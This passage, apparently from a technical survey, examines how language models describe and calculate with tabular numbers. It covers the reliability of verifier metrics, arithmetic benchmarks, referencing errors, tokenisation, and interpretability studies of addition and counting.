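Onderková and colleagues measured a correlation with human annotations of 0.11 for TAPEX and 0.12 for TAPAS. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge with nearly the same instructions as the annotators, reached 0.53.

Zhao and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2023: 0.705 for TAPAS and 0.804 for TAPEX. They compared the average scores of eight systems, and human evaluators judged between 54 and 83 per cent of each system's sentences true. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, and it is easier to tell a weak system from a strong one than to tell good systems apart. A verifier can therefore rank very different models reasonably well and still be unreliable for newer models or single operations.

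A verifier can be more accurate on its own training task and still judge generated text less well. TAPEX was right on 84.2 per cent of the TabFact statements, against 80.9 per cent for GPT-4 with a chain of thought, yet GPT-4's scores agreed slightly better with human judgements of generated text. Zhao and colleagues suspect that TAPAS and TAPEX had adapted too closely to TabFact. Workers made TabFact's false statements by rewriting true ones, and errors in generated text can look quite different.

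SP-Acc has an even more serious problem with strong models. GPT-4, prompted without examples, scored 43.2 per cent, slightly below the 43.6 per cent for GPT-2 with the template step. But people judged 90 per cent of GPT-4's sentences true, compared with 54 per cent of GPT-2's.

The verifiers also disagree with each other. In Trigg's study, half of the sentences that TAPAS or TAPEX rejected were rejected by only one of the two. Between NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, the share was 73 per cent. Trigg looked more closely at superlatives by Llama 3.3 70B, where disagreement was among the strongest. TAPEX alone rejected 26 sentences, of which 17 were wrong. Table-BERT, the verifier behind NLI-Acc, alone rejected ten, of which only two were wrong. A sentence that both TAPAS and TAPEX accept is usually faithful to its form, according to Trigg's human check, but their rejections are much less dependable.

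### Sums and averages with an answer key

Tests with numeric answers don't need verifiers, because a program can calculate the right answer. *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 series of yearly figures from line charts on subjects such as crime and national debt. Each model was given five examples and asked for only the answer. Calculated answers counted as correct if they were within 5 per cent of the true value. The scores below are shares of correct answers. Llama 2 7B is one of the weakest models in the study, and OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a chain of thought before it answers.

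| Task | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two years is higher | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Maximum within a range of years | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Sum within a range of years | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Average within a range of years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o shows much of the 2020 pattern. It always finds the maximum but gets only half of the sums right, even with the 5 per cent tolerance. These results are stronger evidence than the verifier scores because the right answer is known and does not appear in the prompt. The pattern disappears in o1, which gets every maximum, average and sum right when the question covers the whole series.

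GPT-4o does better on averages than on sums, even though an average requires a sum and then a division. The tolerance probably explains this. For the football matches, any average from 9,500 to 10,500 would count as correct, so a model could copy the Derby attendance of 10,200. No single attendance is close to the total of 50,000. Llama 2's results support this explanation. It got 41 per cent of the averages right but only 5 per cent of the sums, so it can hardly have calculated most of those averages.

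Restricting the question to certain years makes it harder, because the model must first select the right values. GPT-4o's score for finding the maximum falls from 1.00 to 0.76. Arai and colleagues examined 20 cases in which a small reasoning model gave the wrong average for a range of years, and in every case it had failed to extract the right values.

That explanation does not fit o1's score of 0.23 on the same task. The model got 90 per cent of the sums within a range right, so it could usually select and add the values, and it had no trouble with averages over a whole series. Every model in the study scored between 0.11 and 0.31 on this task, and Llama 2 matched GPT-4o and beat o1. Such similar scores from very different models suggest a problem with the questions or the answer key, although the researchers checked ten answers for each task and found them correct. The result is therefore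 only weak evidence that reasoning models cannot average.

### Longer descriptions of scientific tables

A model that can calculate a sum on request may not include one when it writes a longer description. In *SciTables*, Alizade, Kong and Maity (2026) had five models describe 8,104 tables from computer science papers. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, graded each description from 0 to 3 on ten qualities. The models' average grades ranged from 1.35 to 2.08 for aggregation and from 0.99 to 1.48 for comparison. Every model scored higher on aggregation than on comparison, the opposite of the result in 2020.

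The grading scheme accounts for at least some of this reversal. Grades depend on how much analysis a description contains as well as whether that analysis is correct. A description with no comparison receives 0 for comparison, so a low average can mean that models rarely compared anything. "Aggregation" also covers ranges and general summaries, so "Attendances ranged from 7,000 to 12,000" would qualify, though it requires only a minimum and a maximum.

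Alizade and colleagues gave each table a complexity score based on its mix of cell types, its share of numbers and symbols, and its length relative to the authors' description. Aggregation grades fell as complexity rose, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.26, while comparison grades barely changed. The relationship is weak, since complexity accounts for at most 6.5 per cent of the variation in aggregation grades, but it fits the idea that hard-to-read tables most affect operations over many cells.

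Three of the researchers graded 200 descriptions, and the judge ranked the descriptions' quality much as they did. The rank correlation was 0.87 for aggregation and 0.78 for comparison, the lowest of the ten correlations. The judge therefore seems far more reliable than TAPAS or TAPEX, but the grades do not measure arithmetic separately.

### Misread and missing cells

Some errors arise before any calculation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call these data referencing errors in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) and distinguish two kinds. A model can cite a cell wrongly, for instance by reporting Derby's attendance of 10,200 for the Hull match. It can also omit data it needs, such as the July row when adding up all five attendances.

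The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look for these errors in models' answers to questions about Wikipedia tables. They also gave it the correct final answers, which helped it notice mistakes, and its judgements were accurate in about 93 per cent of the cases checked manually. The share of responses with at least one error ranged from 5.7 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 46.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3-8B made such errors in 14 per cent of its answers to the Wikipedia questions, 34 per cent of its answers about financial reports, and 18 per cent of its descriptions in a table-to-text task.

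Checking only final answers misses some of these errors. On the Wikipedia questions, 47 per cent of the Qwen3-8B responses that contained a referencing error still ended with the right answer. The figure was 66 per cent on a task where the only possible answers were true and false. For example, a model may misquote an attendance figure and still be right that one crowd was larger than another.

Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or misquote anything reduced the error rate only from 14.0 to 12.5 per cent. Reasoning models could reread the table, but after making a mistake they often repeated it from their own text. Training on table questions raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43 to 76 per cent, but its rate of referencing errors also rose slightly, from 17.6 to 19.3 per cent.

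Filtering worked better. Yang and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and kept those in which the judge found the fewest errors. For Llama 4 Scout, this raised average accuracy from 57 to 70 per cent on questions where only some responses had referencing errors. The judge knew the correct answers, so this is close to the most that such filtering could achieve. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect the errors without the answers. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 78 per cent.

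Referencing errors affect some operations more than others. Suppose a model skips one of the five football matches at random but makes no other mistakes. It still reports the largest crowd correctly in four cases out of five, failing only when it skips the June match. Its count of crowds above 10,000 is correct in two cases, when it skips Hull or Leeds in March. Its total is always wrong. Accuracy would therefore be highest for superlatives, lower for counts and lowest for sums, the same order as in 2020, even if the model never made an arithmetic mistake.

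## How models read, compare and add numbers

A model can pick the right cells and still get the numbers wrong. It reads an attendance of 10,200 as text, so it has to derive the size of the crowd from the digits. Comparing two numbers takes much less work than adding them, which may partly explain why models compare numbers more accurately than they add them.

### From digits to tokens

Tokenisers cut numbers in different ways. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tokenisers make every digit a separate token, according to *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). Its tokeniser cuts longer runs of digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, and a comma always ends a group. The dots below mark the cuts.

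| Tokeniser | 9,800 | 10,200 | 9800 | 10200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token (Qwen3, Gemma 3) | 9 · , · 8 · 0 · 0 | 1 · 0 · , · 2 · 0 · 0 | 9 · 8 · 0 · 0 | 1 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 0 |
| Up to three digits per token (Llama 3) | 9 · , · 800 | 10 · , · 200 | 980 · 0 | 102 · 00 |

Dropping the comma changes what the Llama tokens stand for. In "9,800" and "10,200", the first tokens, 9 and 10, both count thousands, so comparing them gives the right order. Without the comma, "9800" starts with 980, which counts tens, and "10200" starts with 102, which counts hundreds, so the smaller number has the larger first token. To interpret the first token correctly, the model must account for how many digits follow it.

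Older vocabularies are less regular. Pythia 6.9B has a token for every whole number only up to 557, and GPT-J only up to 361. A larger number has its own token only if it was common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary, so a round number could be one token while the next number takes two.

### From tokens to size

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned in training. Each layer of the network updates these vectors in two ways. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position. The updated vector is called a hidden state. If 10,200 is split into several tokens, no single embedding contains the number's size, so attention has to combine information from those tokens.

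Wallace and colleagues (2019) found in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that the embeddings of that time contained a surprising amount of numerical information. Small networks trained on word vectors such as GloVe could recover magnitudes up to 1,000. Embeddings built from characters were more precise, while BERT, which splits words into pieces, was less exact.

Newer models also encode size, though only roughly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best probe for Mistral 7B recovered numbers with a typical error of 2.3 per cent in artificial questions and 19 per cent in scientific papers. When two numbers in the artificial questions differed by less than about 15 per cent, comparing the probe's estimates was no better than guessing which number was larger. The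 attendances 9,800 and 10,200 differ by only 4 per cent.

Another probe predicted which number was larger from the hidden states at the end of the question, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. In four of the seven models, it was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the estimated sizes. Those models therefore seem to compare the numbers internally, without relying only on a rough estimate of each one's size.

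### Numbers as strings and as quantities

The same digits can be a quantity, as in 911 spectators, or a label, as in the American emergency number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested how much models mix the two. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

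The first, Levenshtein or edit distance, is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The second measures the difference in size relative to the numbers themselves:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers, the numerical distance is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The researchers add a tiny constant so that the formula also works for 0.) Numerical distance and edit distance can disagree sharply. Turning 9,800 into 7,000 takes two edits and turning it into 10,200 takes three, so 9,800 is closer to 7,000 as a string. But it is numerically far closer to 10,200, at a distance of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for 7,000.

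Marjieh and colleagues converted both distances into similarities and fitted a weighted sum of them to the ratings. They repeated the test with the numbers wrapped in `int()` or `str()`, which in programming mark a value as a whole number or a string. The table shows R², the share of variation in the ratings that each measure accounts for, averaged over the six models.

| How the prompt presented the numbers | Both measures | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
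|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| As whole numbers, `int()` | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| As strings, `str()` | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The two separate shares overlap, because numbers of similar size often have digits in common. A better indication of the influence of strings is how much edit distance adds to a fit that already includes numerical distance. It adds 0.12 for plain numbers, 0.08 for numbers marked as whole numbers and 0.21 for numbers marked as strings. Marking numbers as whole numbers reduced the influence of the string but did not remove it.

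Unfamiliar notation increased the influence of edit distance on the ratings of Llama 3.1 70B. In base 10, numerical distance alone accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance for 11 per cent. In base 4, the shares were 34 and 37 per cent.

The question "How similar are the two numbers?" has no single right answer, so these ratings are not errors. A second experiment used questions that do have a right answer. Each question asked which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, such as 785 parts per million when the choices were 685 and 791. The wrong choice always shared more digits with the target. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices.

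| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing on the longer numbers, while GPT-4o, a stronger model of the same period, was almost always right. Treating numbers as strings can therefore distort a small model's practical decisions. The study did not include reasoning models, and it can't show whether the longer numbers were harder because of their length or because they took more than one token.

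Embedding models depend even more on strings. They turn a whole passage into one vector, which lets a search engine, for example, find passages with similar meanings. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. They used 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000 to check whether the similarity of two numbers' vectors followed the similarity of their strings or the closeness of their values. For 19 models, it followed the strings more closely.

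The size of the gap varied between models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, Google's EmbeddingGemma scored 52 for strings and 3 for values. The older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 28 and 26. Opitz and Michail also found that two widely used models rated "2.5 metres" as more similar to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres", presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike.

The standard similarity score might have missed accurate sizes encoded in the vectors. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict physical distance from the difference between two vectors, but average agreement rose only from 33 to 36. Still, embedding models learn to place related texts near each other and never have to output a number, so these results are weak evidence about what a text generator can calculate.

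### Why comparing is easier than adding

Comparing two whole numbers in the same notation takes at most two steps. The number with more digits is larger. If both have the same number of digits, the larger number is the one with the higher digit in the first place where they differ. For example, 10,200 is larger than 9,800 because it has five digits and 9,800 has four. Both 10,200 and 12,000 have five digits and start with 1, but 12,000 is larger because its second digit is 2 rather than 0.

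Alphabetical order compares digits from the left without first comparing the lengths of the numbers, so it puts 9,800 after 10,200. Writing the smaller number as 09,800 would correct the order. A "string-based" comparison therefore works only if the model also accounts for the numbers' lengths.

A sum needs every digit. This is the school method for 9,800 + 10,200:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Column total | Digit written | Carry out |
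|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 8 + 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 20,000. In general, if r is the sum of the digits in a column and c is the carry from the right, the digit to write is the remainder when r + c is divided by 10.

A language model writes a total from left to right, although carries move from right to left. It has to produce the 2 first, and that 2 depends on a carry that starts in the hundreds column and passes through the thousands. If the first crowd had been 9,700, the total would have been 19,900, which starts with 1. That change would not affect the comparison, since 9,700 also has four digits.

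Longer tokens reduce the number of columns to add. To add 9,800 and 10,200 in Llama 3's groups of three digits, the model adds 800 and 200 to get 1,000, carries the 1, and adds it to 9 and 10 to get 20. However, a model can easily memorise the sums of all 100 pairs of single digits, but not those of the million pairs of three-digit groups.

A model also has more chances to make a mistake when adding than when comparing. If a model got each digit right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would write a five-digit total correctly only 90 per cent of the time. A comparison can also require many digits, as with 10,200 and 10,201, but such cases are rare. The first digit is enough to compare two random five-digit numbers 89 per cent of the time, and comparisons never involve a carry.

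The test results mostly fit this account. Yuchi and colleagues report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 per cent accuracy. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B a harder test, with pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was right for 94 per cent of the pairs that differed in the units, 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds.

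Those percentages suggest that the model worked with digits. If it had compared rough sizes, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest, because their values are furthest apart, but they were the hardest. Its addition errors suggest the same. Most wrong totals were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and when the model added four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit of the answer.

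### Decimals and mixed notation

The decimal 9.11 is smaller than 9.9 because the whole parts are equal and the first digit after the point is smaller. A model that treats the digits after the point as a whole number compares 11 with 9 and wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger. The same method would be right for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes this error as one of the most pervasive. It attributes the error to tokenisation, since a tokeniser often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11. This can't be the whole explanation. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer in which Qwen2.5 7B wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, even though Qwen2.5's tokeniser separates digits and the model never received 11 as one token. The model made this mistake while writing out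 its steps, so writing them out did not prevent it.

The wording around the numbers may matter too. Llama 3.1 8B makes the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.8, and *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates whether this depends on the prompt's format. If so, tokenisation again can't be the only cause, since the format can change without changing how the tokeniser splits the numbers.

Both examples come from small models released in 2024, so they do not show that the strongest models of late 2026 still make the error. Yuchi and colleagues report perfect scores, which suggests that the error was never universal. In table descriptions, it would matter most for columns of percentages, prices or race times.

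Comparison becomes much harder when the notation differs. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. A model must convert one of the numbers before it can line up the digits. The seven smaller models answered between 50 and 70 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 answered 94 per cent correctly.

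The probes had found the right answer in the same small models' hidden states more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows that the information was present, but the models may not have used it. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number whatever the values were, so their scores of about 50 per cent reflect this fixed pattern rather than many separate failures to compare.

### Rough size and exact last digit

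Language models seem to add quite differently from the way people are taught at school, at least for small numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, it solved 99.7 per cent of new problems. They then extracted a provisional answer from each layer. In the middle layers this answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers refined it.

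Zhou and colleagues found that the model represents numbers partly through Fourier features, which are patterns that repeat at a fixed interval. For a number a and an interval, or period, T, such a pattern consists of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

These two values give the position of a on a circle with T steps. A circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a circle with period 10 gives the last digit. On a circle with a long period, the position changes slowly from one number to the next and gives the number's rough size.

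Together, the long and short periods are enough to identify an answer. For 15 + 93, suppose the long periods place the total between 104 and 112, and the short ones give its last digit as 8. Only 108 fits both. The estimate from the long periods can be several units off without changing the result.

To test whether the model used these patterns, the researchers removed either the long or the short periods from the output of its attention and MLP blocks. The table shows the percentage of sums the model still solved.

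| Where they removed the patterns | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.9 | 27.1 |
| MLP only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |

The MLP blocks therefore supplied most of the answer's rough size, and attention supplied much of the exact remainder. The errors support this reading. When the long-period components were removed from the MLP blocks, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Removing the short-period components from attention produced errors of less than 6.

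This is strong evidence that the patterns are necessary, but only for one model specially trained on one kind of sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show signs of the same method. When they got these sums wrong, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10, as one would expect if the last digit was right and the rough size was wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a similar code in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such extra training. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for overall size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

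To add a and b, the model would turn each circle by the two angles together, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Trigonometry allows this without knowing the angles themselves:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Here a and b stand for the angles of the two numbers on a given circle.

The main test, called activation patching, copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum, then on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced that number's hidden state with the one from the first run and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 8.34. Inserting only the point on the helix, described by nine values, raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. Using a polynomial with nine values raised it by 3.09.

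The helix did even better on subtracting 23, recovering 95 per cent of the effect, but it did worse on some other tasks. It recovered only 66 per cent for multiplication by 1.5, so these models probably encode numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that turns the two original points into the point for the sum. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity, but their experiments provide stronger evidence for the step's inputs and outputs than for how it works.

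### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a less orderly mechanism in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied the same GPT-J and Pythia models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to about 1,000. In Llama 3 8B, they first identified the components that matter by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different problem. The resulting circuit reproduced 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the score given to the right answer and only on problems the model already solved.

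Within the later MLP blocks of that circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one kind of simple rule. For instance, one neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules depended on whether a number was even or fell within a certain interval. For 226 − 68, several such rules each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

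They checked this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where that rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. The model could still solve many of the problems where the rule applied because other rules supported the same answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules.

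The approach also gives a clue to why sums fail. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had slightly more relevant neurons than the solved ones, but those neurons gave the right answer a somewhat smaller total boost. A wrong answer could therefore score slightly higher than the right one even though most of the necessary rules were active.

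The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the helix's period-2 circle, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 uses approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons followed the periods of the helix. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out one general method or a collection of memorised cases. This matters for numbers outside the tested range, where a general method should still work but memorised cases might not.

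### The two paths in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's MLP blocks out of "features", units that often have a recognisable meaning, and traced how these features activate one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. A second path contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to an answer ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

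The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in ordinary text. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of business figures where a column of costs rose by a fixed amount. So the model can use its addition circuit while writing about data, without an explicit sum in the prompt.

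Llama 3.1 8B appears to reuse its circuit in a similar way. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), it converts months into ordinary numbers and adds them using circles with periods from 2 to 100. To find the month three months after April, for example, it would add 3 to 4 and convert the 7 back into July.

Swapping features in Claude gave good evidence that this part affects the answer, but it did not show what share of Claude's arithmetic works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases.

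When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned such explanations from people's writing, but had to develop its own way of calculating without writing out the steps. A model's explanation of an attendance total is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated that total.

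### Carries in longer sums

Most of these experiments used numbers that fit into one token, which excludes both 9,800 and 10,200. Wen and colleagues studied longer sums in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each and examined its hidden state as it wrote each digit of the answer.

Their explanation starts from the columns to the right of the digit that the model is about to write. Let r₁ be the sum of the digits in the nearest column, r₂ the sum in the next one, and so on. The "carry potential" is

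Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the first digit of 9,800 + 10,200, Φ is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so the carry is 1 and the total starts with 2. For 9,700 + 10,200, Φ is one hundredth lower, 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so the carry is 0 and the total starts with 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If so, mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two, as they found. Their formula accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in error rates, with a typical error in Φ of about 0.05. With an error of that size, the model would get the first digit of 9,800 + 10,200 wrong half the time, because any underestimate would lose the carry. The error is probably smaller in such a short sum, so the example illustrates the difficulty but does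 not predict a failure rate.

The team also found the direction in the hidden state that separates carries of 1 from carries of 2, and shifted the state along it until the model wrote a different digit. States that had produced errors near a threshold needed a shift of only 0.1 to 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for typical correct states. This supports the idea that the model represents the carry on a continuous scale.

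In a further test, the researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the hidden state, then combined them to correct the output. With both probes, 86.7 per cent of the digits were right. Replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised this to 90.5 per cent, and replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised it to 96.0 per cent. The carry, which is not needed to compare numbers, was thus the main source of error. It can also be larger when more numbers are added, reaching at most 1 for two numbers, 2 for three and 4 for all five attendances.

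A network can learn to represent carries more explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the hidden state at each space to store the carry for the next digit. The paper suggests that large general models have not learned this method because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

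## Counting and totalling many items

To total a column, a model must be able to add numbers, find every row that belongs in the total and give each row the same weight. Counting has the same requirements, although each row adds only 1. In a single pass, a transformer combines information from many rows mainly through attention, which produces averages.

### Why attention gives proportions

Attention gives a score to each position that the model can draw on. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

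αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where vᵢ is the information taken from position i.

Suppose each row of the match table is marked 1 if the crowd was above 10,000 and 0 otherwise. If attention gives each of the n rows equal weight, 1/n, and k rows are marked 1, the output is k/n. For the five matches this is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Ten matches with six crowds above 10,000 would also give 0.6, so the count could be three or six for the same output. The output is enough to evaluate "most", which depends only on the proportion.

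To recover k, the network must represent n and multiply the proportion by it. It also needs more precision as the table grows. The proportions for neighbouring counts, k/n and (k + 1)/n, differ by 1/n, which is 0.2 for five rows but only 0.002 for 500. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which values near 0.6 are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. With more than 256 rows, two neighbouring counts could round to the same value. This is not a hard limit, because a network can gain precision by spreading a quantity over several numbers.

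Attention could instead concentrate on the k matching rows, giving each a weight of 1/k, and the network could compute k from any one of those weights. This method doesn't need n, but it makes large counts even harder to tell apart. The weights 1/3 and 1/4 differ by 0.083, while 1/100 and 1/101 differ by 0.0001.

### Where the count can come from

The average of identical items is the same however many there are. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that a transformer cannot count tokens at all if it lacks both position information and a causal mask, the rule that lets each position see only earlier ones. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, describe a similar problem with lists of different items, where writing the whole list twice doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged. A model therefore needs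 information about position or length to count correctly.

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether small GPT-2-style models of up to four layers could count beyond their training range. The models read a row of identical symbols and had to output the running count at each one. They were trained on counts up to 50 and tested on counts from 51 to 100.

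Models without position information scored only 2 per cent, even on the counts they had trained on. A model that produces the same number at all 50 positions would get the same score, because it is right exactly once. Models with rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use, also scored 2 per cent. Rotary embeddings change the attention weights, but a weighted average of identical values is the same whatever the weights are.

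Other methods add position information directly to each token's vector. Models using these methods scored 100 per cent on counts up to 50 and 0 per cent on higher counts. They had learned the counts in the training range but not that each further item adds one.

The result depended strongly on the training data. When training included a second symbol with counts up to 100, models with rotary embeddings or no position information also counted the first symbol perfectly from 51 to 100. No method of encoding position worked best on every version of the task. Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, succeeded on every version. They can add 1 to their running memory for each item.

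A transformer can imitate such a counter only by passing a running count from layer to layer. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that the number of layers limits how often a transformer can update its state in one pass. According to *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a model with N layers could count this way only up to about N, or a fixed multiple of it. The averaging methods avoid this limit because they process all the items at once.

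### Why totals and averages also fail

Totalling has the same problem as counting. If each row carried its attendance as a plain number, equal attention would return the average, 10,000. The network would then have to multiply by five to get the total of 50,000, so it would again need the number of rows. The multiplication also enlarges any error, so an average that is off by 200 gives a total that is off by 1,000.

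By this reasoning, averages should be among the easiest operations, yet GPT-2 failed on them completely. One reason is that attention must give equal weight to every attendance and none to any other cell. Suppose it gives 28 per cent of the weight to the June match, which has the largest number, and 18 per cent to each of the other four. The result is

0.28 × 12,000 + 0.18 × (9,800 + 10,200 + 7,000 + 11,000) = 10,200

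This is 200 too high and looks just like a copied Derby attendance, although the model has copied nothing.

A more basic problem is that the tokeniser splits numbers. If each digit is a separate token, the first digits of the five attendances are 9, 1, 7, 1 and 1. Their average, 3.8, is meaningless because the 9 and 7 stand for thousands and the 1s for ten thousands. Before averaging, the network must combine the digits of each attendance and store all five numbers in the same way.

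Even then, averaging works only if the stored values lie on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, which represents ratios rather than differences, equal attention to the five attendances would give about 9,840. Some models represent last digits on a circle, which causes another error. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, but the point halfway between them on a circle of ten digits is 0.

These examples show what a single round of attention can't do by itself. A large network has many later layers that can correct for uneven weights or convert between scales. The derivation therefore explains why counts and totals take extra computation, but it does not prove that a model must get them wrong.

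### What the proofs rule out

Yehudai and colleagues study the task of counting how often the last token in a sequence has appeared. They show that the task is easy if the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens. Each token can then have its own direction, and attention can produce a histogram, a list of how often each token occurs. For any given sequence length, one layer with a single attention calculation, or head, is enough.

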